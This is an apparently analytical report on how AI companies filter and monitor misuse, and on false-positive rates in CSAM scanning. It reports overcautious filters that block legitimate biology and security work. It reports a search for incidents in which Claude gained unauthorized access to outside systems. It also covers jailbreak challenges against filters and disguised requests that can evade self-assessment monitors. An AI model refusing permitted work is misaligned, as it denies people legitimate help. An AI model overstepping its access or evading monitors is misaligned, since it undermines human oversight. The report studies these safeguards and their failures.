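The company also had evidence that the model could be dangerous in skilled hands. In an exercise for its system card, teams of PhD-level biologists and AI specialists used the model to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease in 16 hours. Two of the three teams of general microbiologists outperformed all three teams that included specialists in plant disease, which suggests that the model made up for missing expertise. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The exercise is modest evidence because it had only six teams and none worked without the model. It also involved trained scientists doing advanced design work, so it supports blocking professional-level biology much better than it supports blocking everyday questions, such as one about giraffes.

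Molecular design, virology and toxicology stayed off limits, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity filter in the next version, Fable 5.1. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 often blocked. Anthropic did not separate the effect of this change from that of improvements in the classifier. The filter should now allow a request to find the weaknesses in a login page's source code, which it often blocked before, although nobody had learned anything new about the people who send such requests.

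Some ambiguous requests still go to an older model, including requests to run authorized test attacks, write exploits, and scan compiled programs for vulnerabilities. The distinction between source code and compiled programs may be a rough proxy for authorization, since people who have a private program's source code are more likely to be responsible for it. But much source code is public, and many legitimate researchers study programs whose code they don't have.

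In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had kept a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber abilities. The filters produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of coding tasks, gives a rough idea of how much the remaining filters reduce performance on technical work. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, scored 60.9%. Some of the five-point gap could be noise, though Anthropic expects its filters to lower Fable's benchmark scores. An average user won't notice a gap of that size, but a person whose tasks all resemble the blocked ones will repeatedly get the older model.

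### Access for vetted users

Anthropic's longer-term answer is to verify who its users are. Its Cyber Verification Program for security teams and Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists give approved people and organizations versions of its models with looser filters in their own field, while the other safeguards stay on. For example, a virologist in the life sciences program could use Mythos 5.1 for research without gaining access to its hacking abilities.

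When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organizations could use it, and the life sciences scheme had just enrolled its first participants. It has since widened the cybersecurity scheme. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and vetted organizations can use Mythos 5.2.

Vetting provides information missing from the text of a request, but it also changes who is left using the public model. Suppose that 10,000 people ask a public model to develop an exploit and ten of them are attackers, a base rate of 0.1%. If 9,000 professionals move to a vetted scheme and the attackers don't, ten of the remaining 1,000 people are attackers. The base rate rises to 1%, which makes it easier to justify blocking all exploit requests. The 990 harmless people who remain are those least likely to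 pass vetting, such as students, hobbyists, independent researchers, and professionals in countries that the scheme doesn't yet cover. For them the block may become permanent, because the company now hears fewer complaints from influential customers.

Vetting can also let attackers through if they join an approved organization or steal the login of someone who works there.

### The pause on general release

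Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and wrote that the delays were costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the pause to safeguards that aren't yet strong enough to prevent misuse. The pause lasts until the company's misuse classifiers improve, and the models people already use remain available.

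This reverses Anthropic's choice in June, when it released Fable 5 behind very broad filters. In August it still defended that decision as better than a delay of weeks or months, but it chose to delay its newer models. A plausible explanation is that broad filters stop being a good substitute for a precise classifier once a model is capable enough, because they would have to block so much that general release would lose most of its value.

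Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, argues that the announcement cost Anthropic little because the products that bring in money had arrived on schedule. Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Fable 5.2 came out just before Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The commentary mainly criticises a separate six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, which nobody outside the company can verify. The same complaint applies to the release pause, since Anthropic alone decides when its filters are good enough.

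Amodei argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Tech Trenches itself reports one example, a post in which he wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also describes a possible outside check. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants legislation to require them, along with testing and audits.

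Embedded evaluators could confirm that the company is holding models back. To judge whether the filters are ready, they would need a stated standard, such as a maximum share of harmless biology and debugging requests that a filter may block and a minimum share of exploit requests that it must catch.

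## Monitoring after the reply: what AI companies report about flagged conversations

Claude Fable 5's filters had to run while the user waited. AI companies also run monitors that check conversations after the model has replied and can flag them but don't block anything. Users who are wrongly flagged still get the full answer, so a company can accept many more false flags from a monitor than from a filter. Anthropic and OpenAI have explained how several of these monitors work but have published little about how often the flags are correct.

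### Why a later check can make more mistakes

Anthropic's self-assessment monitor has a false-positive rate of 1%. That is about 20 times the refusal rate of the filters that Cunningham and colleagues tested on live traffic, which refused 0.05% of queries, although the monitor's rate counts conversations. In a million harmless conversations, a 1% rate would lead to 10,000 wrongful refusals by a filter, or 10,000 further checks if a monitor flagged the conversations instead. If a stronger model does those checks, and each check causes a thousandth of the loss of a wrongful refusal, the total loss equals that of about ten refusals.

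A later check can also be more thorough. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says monitoring classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they don't face the same limits on time and computing. The first stage of a later check can be very broad. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that year of about 481 million internal transcripts, mostly from tests and training runs, for cases where Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. A person reading 25 an hour would have needed 368,000 hours.

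The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This is limited evidence that the search was thorough, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four.

By the time a later check runs, the user already has the answer, so monitoring works best against harm that takes a long time to prepare. Anthropic assumes in its safeguards report that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological or chemical weapon. In a public challenge, 339 people got an earlier filtered system to answer the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got all eight answers, and each spent an estimated 33 hours or more. Monitoring has many chances to detect an attacker who works for that long. Anthropic admits that its protection is weaker when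 an attacker needs only a little help.

A false flag still affects the user. According to Business Today, users can't see self-assessment results, and Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for investigation. Someone may then read it, and a user who doesn't know about the flag can't object.

When the response is very mild, a company can flag conversations even more freely. Anthropic shows a banner with helplines when a classifier on Claude.ai detects possible suicidal thoughts. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide, which is a sensible default because the banner barely inconveniences a novelist.

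### Self-assessment, step by step

When Claude gets the instruction to assess a conversation, it has just processed the whole text and its intermediate calculations are still in memory, so it only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, an article in Bengali, reports about ten tokens of extra output and under 2% extra computing, compared with about 24% for an earlier Anthropic system. Because the assessment takes so little extra computing, Anthropic can run it on a large share of its traffic.

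Self-assessment can also detect kinds of misuse that its training didn't cover. Researchers removed some examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, and Claude still caught 90% of those threats, according to Prothom Alo.

The detection figures, 78% overall and 94% for high-priority conversations, measure agreement with a stronger classifier, a language model that judges conversations by following written instructions.

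The share of real misuse that self-assessment catches could be very different from 78%. Suppose a million conversations include 100 cases of serious misuse, and the stronger classifier flags 95 of them along with 1,000 harmless conversations. Self-assessment then flags 78% of those 1,095 and misses 241, which could include all 95 real cases or none of them. The 94% figure suggests that self-assessment does better on serious cases, but the stronger classifier also supplied the severity labels.

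This problem affects the 1% false-positive rate less. Presumably that rate is the share of conversations that self-assessment flagged and the stronger classifier did not. In the example, at most five of those roughly 10,000 flags could be real misuse that the stronger classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues do report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that no other method had found.

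The table shows the flags in a million conversations, treating 78% as the true-positive rate.

| Harmful conversations | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |

The last row may be realistic for self-assessment as a whole, because "potentially harmful" includes any request that may break Anthropic's usage policy. The first row is a better guide for rare and serious misuse, and reading its flags would again take about 400 hours.

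Reviewers are meant to use each assessment's priority score to decide which flags to read first. Suppose ten of the 100 harmful conversations in the first row are high-priority, and self-assessment gives nine of them a high score. If it also gives a high score to 1 in 100 of the false flags, reviewers have 109 conversations to read, which takes between four and five hours, and about 8% are real. If it gives a high score to 1 in 10, they have about 1,000 to read and under 1% are real. For half of the conversations with high scores to be real, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the false flags could get a high score. Reviewers who read only the conversations with high scores would miss the other 69 harmful ones that the system flagged.

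Another weakness is that the same model answers the request and then assesses it. If a user disguises a request well enough for Claude to answer it, the disguise may also fool Claude's assessment. Self-assessment would then miss the conversations that most need a second check. Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss harm when users deliberately evade it.

Even so, in August 2026 it identified more than 100,000 cases related to child sexual abuse, which Anthropic reported to the authorities, according to Prothom Alo. All of them were linked to one customer, so the number of cases can't be read as a count of people.

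### Comparing groups of conversations with flags

Anthropic had already found a way to look for classifier errors without labelling individual conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system in which a model notes the topic of each conversation and leaves out private details. The system then groups similar conversations, uses a model to write a title and summary for each group, and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. A final check removes groups whose summaries contain private information. Analysts can view the remaining groups and colour them by their safety classifier scores.

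If classifiers flag a large share of a group of conversations whose summary is plainly harmless, they are probably making false flags, and if they flag few conversations in a group whose summary describes abuse, they are probably missing misuse. Clio showed that classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers asking for help with their own résumés, which contain personal information, programmers asking about security, and players discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. It also showed that classifiers sometimes missed prohibited content when a user asked Claude to translate it.

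Comparing flag rates by topic is a good way to find people like the virologist, whose false flags don't show up in an overall average. A group of conversations about virus biology with a 20% flag rate would stand out on a service where the average is 1%.

Clio is much worse at finding a single misuser than at finding misuse that involves many accounts. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 it would contain only ten misuse conversations, and the rule against small groups would probably remove them. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines.

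In a test on 19,476 artificial chats, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A 6% error rate hardly matters for web development, which accounts for over 10% of conversations, but for a topic that makes up 0.01% of traffic, the misplaced conversations could easily outnumber those that belong there.

### Published base rates

OpenAI has published rates for a related task, finding users in distress. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users then, so the estimates correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a lower rate than for users.

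OpenAI warned that conversations showing signs of psychosis or mania are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can change the figures a lot. If its method wrongly counted 0.03% of other users as showing these signs, those errors would make up more than 40% of the published rate of 0.07%. If it instead missed half of the real cases and had no false positives, the true rate would be twice the published one.

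These figures describe people who may need help, most of whom are not misusing anything. Published information about misuse itself consists mostly of selected cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks to fake dating apps. Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel activity it had found and notes that they "aren't typical misuse", so they can't be used to estimate a base rate.

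One of the few results from human review concerns contractors rather than ordinary users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a check first reported in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). After the company discovered that the filters had been off, Claude Sonnet 5 scanned everything the contractors involved had written during that period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk for biology. If the scan covered all 133 million chats, that is about nine in a million.

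Of the 1,197 flagged conversations, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people test a model by trying to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful were potentially dual use. The precision among these 62 was zero, or a few per cent if the dual-use conversations count as misuse. The 378 red-teaming conversations were probably flagged correctly based on their text, since the testers were deliberately asking for harmful content, but they weren't misuse.

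Staff also read a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts and found nothing clearly concerning in them either. That result is consistent with as many as 34 bad transcripts among the 378. This matters because Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. As with the login-page request, a reader might not be able to tell from the transcript whether the tester was malicious or honest.

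### Penalties that build up over time

OpenAI assigns risk levels to requests from companies that build products on its models. A company whose requests repeatedly reach a high level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the company's access to the model.

A rule that counts flags per company can penalise large customers for their size. If a classifier wrongly rates 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations as high-risk, an app with a million conversations a month would get about 100 false ratings, while one with 1,000 would usually get none. OpenAI doesn't specify how many high-risk ratings count as "repeatedly". It recommends that companies attach a *safety identifier* to each request, a code that stands for one end user without revealing who they are. OpenAI can then act against that user instead of the whole company.

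OpenAI's first penalty for an individual is to hold back the reply while it runs more checks, then either release or stop it. A wrongly suspected user loses only some time. For what it calls a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks the user's identifier completely and currently can't unblock it. It also asks companies to stop blocked people from opening new accounts, so a mistaken block may be permanent. The classifier therefore needs very high precision, which a high score doesn't guarantee when misuse is rare. OpenAI currently applies these restrictions to suspicious biology and chemistry activity, where legitimate specialists are most likely to be falsely flagged.

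In its own apps, Anthropic may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules, then restore the normal setting after a period with few or no violations. Earlier misuse raises the probability that a new flag is correct, which supports the added sensitivity. But if the earlier flags were false, the more sensitive filter will produce more false flags. A virologist whose legitimate questions were wrongly flagged might keep triggering the filter and never return to the normal setting.

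### Leaving the review to the customer

Anthropic's newest system looks for patterns across many requests. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic had already summarized interactions in which Claude operated a computer for the user, for the same purpose.

Such monitoring requires someone to store the conversations. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all data from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, and business customers objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposed a compromise in which the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage. The company argued that it needed some monitoring because attackers sometimes steal a customer's login details, which is hard to detect without looking for abnormal traffic.

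Enterprise Frontier Safeguards opened as a public beta on November 23, 2026. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud provider runs Anthropic's software on the stored data in occasional 15-minute scans. If the software finds a possible problem, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic. The alert, called a Safety Case, lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic's staff can't read the transcripts and that the Safety Case contains no prompts or replies.

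Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) adds that the customer's team can't read the stored safety data directly either, so reviewers presumably have to use the identification numbers to find the conversations in other records. The system looks for deliberate misuse and for AI agents that exceed their instructions. It doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch jobs or some agent sessions.

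The customer can often settle a case that Anthropic can't. If an employee asks Claude to find weaknesses in the company's login page, the security team can check whether testing that page is the employee's job, which a reviewer who has only the text can't do. But if the customer is responsible for the misuse, it reviews its own case, and Anthropic can't check the verdict against the conversation.

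False alerts could also overwhelm a small security team. Suppose a company's employees and agents have 10,000 conversations a week, and the monitor raises one false alert for every 1,000. That makes 520 false alerts a year. If the company has one real theft of login details that year, the team has to find it among them, and like Axelsson's security officer, it may learn to ignore the alerts. Grouping flags into cases should reduce the number of false alerts, but the size of the reduction depends on the false-alert rate for whole patterns, which is hard to measure when real attacks are rare.

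### What companies don't publish

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the precision of their flags after human review. Calculating it for Anthropic would require the company to report how many flagged conversations its staff read in a given period and how many of those they judged to be misuse. Mariaccia and colleagues note that outside researchers have no access to the leading companies' monitoring systems, so they can't measure this precision.

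| Missing figure | Closest published figure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Precision after human review | No clear misuse in 62 contractor transcripts | How many flagged users are misusers |
| Share of confirmed misuse that monitors catch | 78% agreement with a stronger classifier | How much misuse both systems miss |
| False-positive rates by occupation | 1% average for self-assessment | How often monitors flag biologists or security testers |
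| Base rate of serious misuse | OpenAI's estimates for suicide risk and psychosis | The share of users or conversations involved |
| Cases that reviewers can't settle | A few case studies | How many penalties rest on uncertain intent |

Companies have good reason to keep thresholds and detection methods secret, because attackers could use them. Publishing precision after review carries little of this risk, since the figure wouldn't help anyone word a request to avoid a flag. A low figure would be embarrassing, but 1% precision can be reasonable for a monitor whose flags lead only to a second check.

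A single precision figure would also hide cases that remain unsettled after investigation. The chikungunya case is one of five such biology cases in Anthropic's September report, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*. Counting those five as confirmed misuse would raise the reported precision, and counting them as mistakes would lower it, so a company would need to publish a separate total for unsettled cases.

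Measuring missed misuse is harder, but Anthropic has one source of reliable labels. In its 2025 safeguards report, it planned to run its monitors on participants in its bug bounty programme, who are all known to be attacking the system. The share the monitors catch would be a true-positive rate that doesn't depend on another classifier's labels, but it would apply only to people who attack the way paid testers do.

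## Scanning for child abuse images: what the police found in the reports

AI companies don't publish how many of their flags are correct, but outsiders do check the results of one older kind of screening. Platforms report suspected sexual images of children to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards reports about users abroad to police in those users' countries. Staff at Germany's federal police, the BKA, read the reports they receive and count how many concern a crime.

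The correct label is also easier to determine for child abuse images than for most misuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues note in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) that possessing such images is a crime in most of the world. A reviewer can usually judge an image without knowing the user's intent, but nobody can judge the login-page request that way.

### Matching known images and classifying new ones

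Platforms use two methods. The older one, hash matching, compares each upload's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of images that people have already confirmed as abuse. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the best-known example. Two images match if their hashes are similar enough. Allowing a larger difference between hashes catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

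A harmless photo can match only if its hash happens to be close to one on the list, or if somebody added a harmless picture to the list by mistake. A photo of a toddler in the bath may have the same subject as an abuse image, but it is very unlikely to have nearly the same pattern of light and dark. Parents of small children therefore shouldn't get many more false matches than other people.

Hash matching can't find new images, so platforms also use classifiers. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two ways to build one. Developers can train a model on real abuse images, or they can combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which avoids handling illegal material. The second kind misses abuse without visible nudity or a visible face, and it can flag a family's bath photo because the photo shows a nude child. A classifier is therefore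 likely to wrongly flag the same families repeatedly, as a biology filter does with virologists.

The European Commission's evaluation of voluntary scanning, *Bericht der Kommission über die Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), shows how rare abuse material is among scanned items. Of the five companies that reported, only two disclosed how much they had scanned. Microsoft scanned more than 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023 and identified more than 32,000 as abuse material, or about 1 in 366,000. LinkedIn scanned more than 24 million images from the EU and identified two as abuse material.

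The table applies two assumed false-positive rates to those volumes. One in a million is a plausible order of magnitude for hash matching, and 0.1% would be good for a classifier.

| | Microsoft, worldwide | LinkedIn, EU images |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse items found | 32,000 | 2 |
| False flags at 1 in a million | 11,700 | 24 |
| Precision | 73% | 8% |
| False flags at 0.1% | 11.7 million | 24,000 |
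| Precision | 0.3% | 0.008% |

A classifier would also find images that aren't on any list, so these figures slightly understate its precision. But even if it found ten times as many images as Microsoft did, its precision would be under 3%.

### What the German police counted

In 2024 the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, received 205,728 reports from NCMEC, of which 106,353 (51.7%) were criminally relevant under German law and 99,375 were not (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). In 2023, according to a Bundestag paper, 89,336 of 180,287 reports were relevant, or just under half.

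Newer figures are less complete. In *Keine Entwarnung* (2026), the BKA counts more than 100,000 relevant reports for 2025 but does not give the total number received. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, writes that more than 500 reports a day were still arriving in June 2026 and that slightly more than half were relevant.

A precision of around 50% is far better than the 0.9% in the running example, even though abuse images are much rarer than 1 in 10,000 on the services that disclosed their volumes. To reach 50% from Microsoft's rate, the whole chain of checks would have to be about 390,000 times more likely to pass on an abuse image than a harmless one, compared with 90 times for the classifier in the running example. This comparison is rough because the German reports come from many companies. Much of the difference probably comes from the list of confirmed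 images and from reviewers at some companies who look at an image before reporting it.

The BKA's figure therefore covers reports that remained after several checks. It also combines reports from hash matches, classifier flags and other sources, so it can't show which method produced the 99,375 that were not relevant.

### Why "not relevant" doesn't mean "false"

Some of those reports were probably correct by the platform's own standard. Under German law, for example, approaching a child online for sexual purposes is a crime only if the child is under 14, according to taz's *Sexuelle Gewalt gegen Kinder* (2026). A platform that bans adults from sexually approaching any minor could correctly flag a conversation with a 15-year-old that the German police could correctly file as not relevant.

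Other reports are real mistakes, such as reports of a lawful family photograph from the beach or of pictures a father took of his son for a doctor. Others may contain too little information for the police to judge, perhaps because a message arrived without the picture it refers to. The BKA's two-way count has no separate category for these indeterminate cases.

If all the reports that were not relevant were false flags, precision in 2024 was 51.7%. If half of them were correct under the platform's own rules or US law, precision was about 76%. Critics tend to use the first reading. The left-wing member of parliament Donata Vogtschmidt, whom Meister quotes, calls almost half the reports false and objects that they intrude on the intimate privacy of minors. That intrusion occurs under either reading, because a stranger has looked at the picture.

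Even when a report is relevant, the suspect may not be a dangerous offender. The BKA notes that minors make up about half of the suspects in cases involving such images, and that many of them filmed themselves or passed pictures on without thinking. If a platform flags a 15-year-old's picture of herself, the material is illegal, but she may be the person the law is meant to protect.

The police also make labelling errors, which is a reason not to treat their count as exact. In June 2026 the BKA told a hosting company that it was distributing child pornography, but the material was two lawful YouTube videos. Meister (2026) writes in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* that officers had evidently not checked the videos and that the BKA admitted the mistake only after the news site netzpolitik.org asked about it.

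### Apple's thirty matches

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. To limit false accusations, encryption would have kept the results hidden from Apple until an account had about 30 matches. Staff would then have reviewed the matching pictures and reported confirmed abuse to NCMEC. Apple said it aimed for a chance of less than one in a trillion per year of wrongly flagging any given account.

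Suppose a billion harmless accounts each hold 10,000 photos, and the system wrongly matches one photo in a million. The average account then has 0.01 false matches. If the errors are independent, the number of harmless accounts that reach the threshold falls very quickly as the threshold rises.

| Matches required | Chance for one harmless account | Harmless accounts selected, out of a billion |
|---|---|---|
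| 1 | 1% | 10 million |
| 2 | 0.005% | 50,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 6 million | 165 |
| 5 | Less than 1 in a trillion | Almost certainly none |

A threshold of five matches would have met Apple's target under these assumptions. Apple set it at 30 to allow for larger photo libraries and a higher error rate than estimated. At that threshold, the chance of wrongly flagging an account stays below one in a trillion even if the system wrongly matches 1 photo in 2,000, which is 500 times the assumed rate.

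A threshold of 30 matches does not protect against errors that occur together. Someone who holds down the shutter button may take 30 almost identical pictures, and perceptual hashing is designed to give such pictures similar hashes. If one falsely matched a known abuse image, all 30 could, and the account would reach the threshold unless the system counted near-copies once. An attacker could also send a victim 30 harmless-looking pictures altered to match known abuse images, so the final human check still mattered. A threshold of 30 would not protect users if the system used a classifier, because at a 1% false-positive rate a parent's 10,000 photos would produce about 100 flags.

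The threshold would also have missed many real offenders. The European Commission lists 1,558 abuse items that Google found in 2023 and 635 accounts that had sent at least one. At most 51 of those accounts could have sent 30 items, so at least 92% would have stayed below Apple's threshold. People probably store more photos than they send in messages, so Apple might have caught a larger share than these figures suggest.

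Privacy advocates and security researchers objected mainly that Apple would scan people's own devices and that governments might demand additions to the list. Apple delayed the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022.

### OpenAI's image classifier

OpenAI had been checking uploaded files by matching them against known abuse images and using a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to find new ones, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*. On November 16, 2026, the company released its own classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), free to vetted organisations. In an evaluation on images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection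 Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, the new one flags 520 with the same number of real cases among them. Its precision is 1.92 times as high (1 ÷ 0.52), which agrees with OpenAI's statement that a flagged image is about twice as likely to show abuse. The effect on people who are wrongly flagged depends on the old tool's precision.

| Old precision | New precision | Reduction in false flags |
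|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 10% | 19% | 53% |
| 25% | 48% | 64% |
| 50% | 96% | 96% |

In the running example, the same improvement would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.7%, but reviewers would have about half as much to read.

Companies that tested the classifier early reported higher precision. Reviewers at fal, which hosts AI image and video generators, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. That result covers only the highest-scoring images. On a service where abuse material was ten times rarer, the same threshold would give a precision of about 20%. The video company invideo AI said one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but how often staff chose to ban isn't quite the same as precision.

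Finding "the same number" of abusive images also doesn't show how many both tools missed. OpenAI published the classifier's detection rates by group in its model card, a document that describes how a model was built and tested. Rodriguez and colleagues highlight the lowest rate, which was for abuse images tagged as showing Black children. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of these images, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it missed 2.5 to 4 times as large a share. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, since no other developer of such a classifier has published comparable figures and the other developers' figures could be worse.

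*More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), by ROOST, an organisation that makes free safety software, adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. Organisations must have a way to review flagged images before they can get access to the classifier.

### The dispute over private messages in the EU

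EU privacy law forbids companies to monitor messages without their users' consent, but the EU has made temporary exceptions for abuse scanning since 2021. Negotiators are now arguing over a permanent law, which opponents call "Chat Control". In December 2026, more than 600 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter against broad scanning. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control* (2026), they argue that nobody can currently build a reliable system for detecting new abuse images or grooming (sexual approaches to children) with error rates "below a few percent".

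With a 2% false-positive rate, scanning Microsoft's 11.7 billion items would wrongly flag 234 million, more than 7,000 for each abuse item the company found in 2023. About 325 full-time reviewers could check all of them in a year at ten seconds each, but they would be looking at private, harmless items, many of them presumably pictures of children.

The scientists also dispute the accuracy of hash matching, citing studies that found PhotoDNA and similar tools less precise than their makers claim and easy to evade. But false positives are a much smaller problem here, because even with an error rate of one in a million, most of Microsoft's flags would be correct.

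Supporters have a good answer to the calculation for new images. No company has to act at a 2% error rate, because it can set the threshold much higher, accept that it will miss more images, and have people check those the system still flags. The 72% at fal suggests that this can work on some services. Dan Sexton of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes abuse images, has dismissed objections like the scientists' as "misconceptions" about how detection works. His colleague Hannah Swirsky argues that the problem is too large to limit detection to individual suspects.

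The BKA's president, Holger Münch, argues that without a lasting EU law, the police will lose the chance to stop offenders. In support, he told reporters that European providers send his agency about 2,000 reports a year, compared with more than 100,000 relevant ones from the United States.

The expiry of the temporary exception on April 3, 2026 tested part of that argument. The European Parliament had rejected an extension in March by 307 votes to 306, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. The BKA had warned that reports would fall drastically, but they dropped only slightly, and in June the agency told Meister that it couldn't establish a link between the drop and the expiry. Meister concludes that the law is unnecessary. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had kept scanning on other legal grounds, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if scanning stopped. In July, Münch again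 described a gap in detection.

Parliament voted against the exception a second time that month, by 311 to 228, but the Council, which represents the member states, brought it back. As of the start of December, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 lets companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until April 3, 2028. It excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, and negotiators have provisionally agreed to exclude them from the permanent law too.

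The remaining disagreement is partly about base rates. At least nine governments want to let companies search everyone's unencrypted messages for known abuse images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require prior approval. Limiting searches to suspects raises the base rate, and limiting them to known images lowers the false-positive rate, so Parliament's version would produce far fewer false flags, but it would miss offenders whom nobody yet suspects. The Council has insisted that the number of abuse images found must not fall below the present level, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*.

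The Irish government, which chairs the Council, offered a compromise on November 27. HeadTopics' *Chat scanning* reports that the compromise would make voluntary scanning permanent and add compulsory orders to scan for known and new images, aimed at individual users or specific parts of a service. A "specific part" could include millions of people. The next negotiating session is on December 8, and if it fails, the temporary rules continue until 2028.

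## Individual decisions: bans, police referrals and missed warnings

The BKA's figures are totals, so they don't show how a company decided what to do about a single account. A few cases have become public in enough detail to follow such a decision, including what staff knew at the time and which rule they applied.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. Some employees wanted to tell the Canadian authorities, but company leaders decided against it, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's rule for reporting a user to the police, called a *referral*, required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company judged that it had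 found no credible or imminent planning and banned the account instead, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*.

On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the town's secondary school before killing herself.

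The contents of the banned account are only partly public. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that the shooter later described them to ChatGPT from a second account. She said she had named a famous real mall as the target and herself as the attacker, but claimed the scenario wasn't real. If her description was accurate, the reviewers had a specific place and person, presented as fiction. Fiction writers rarely cast themselves as the killer, but the text alone couldn't establish what she intended.

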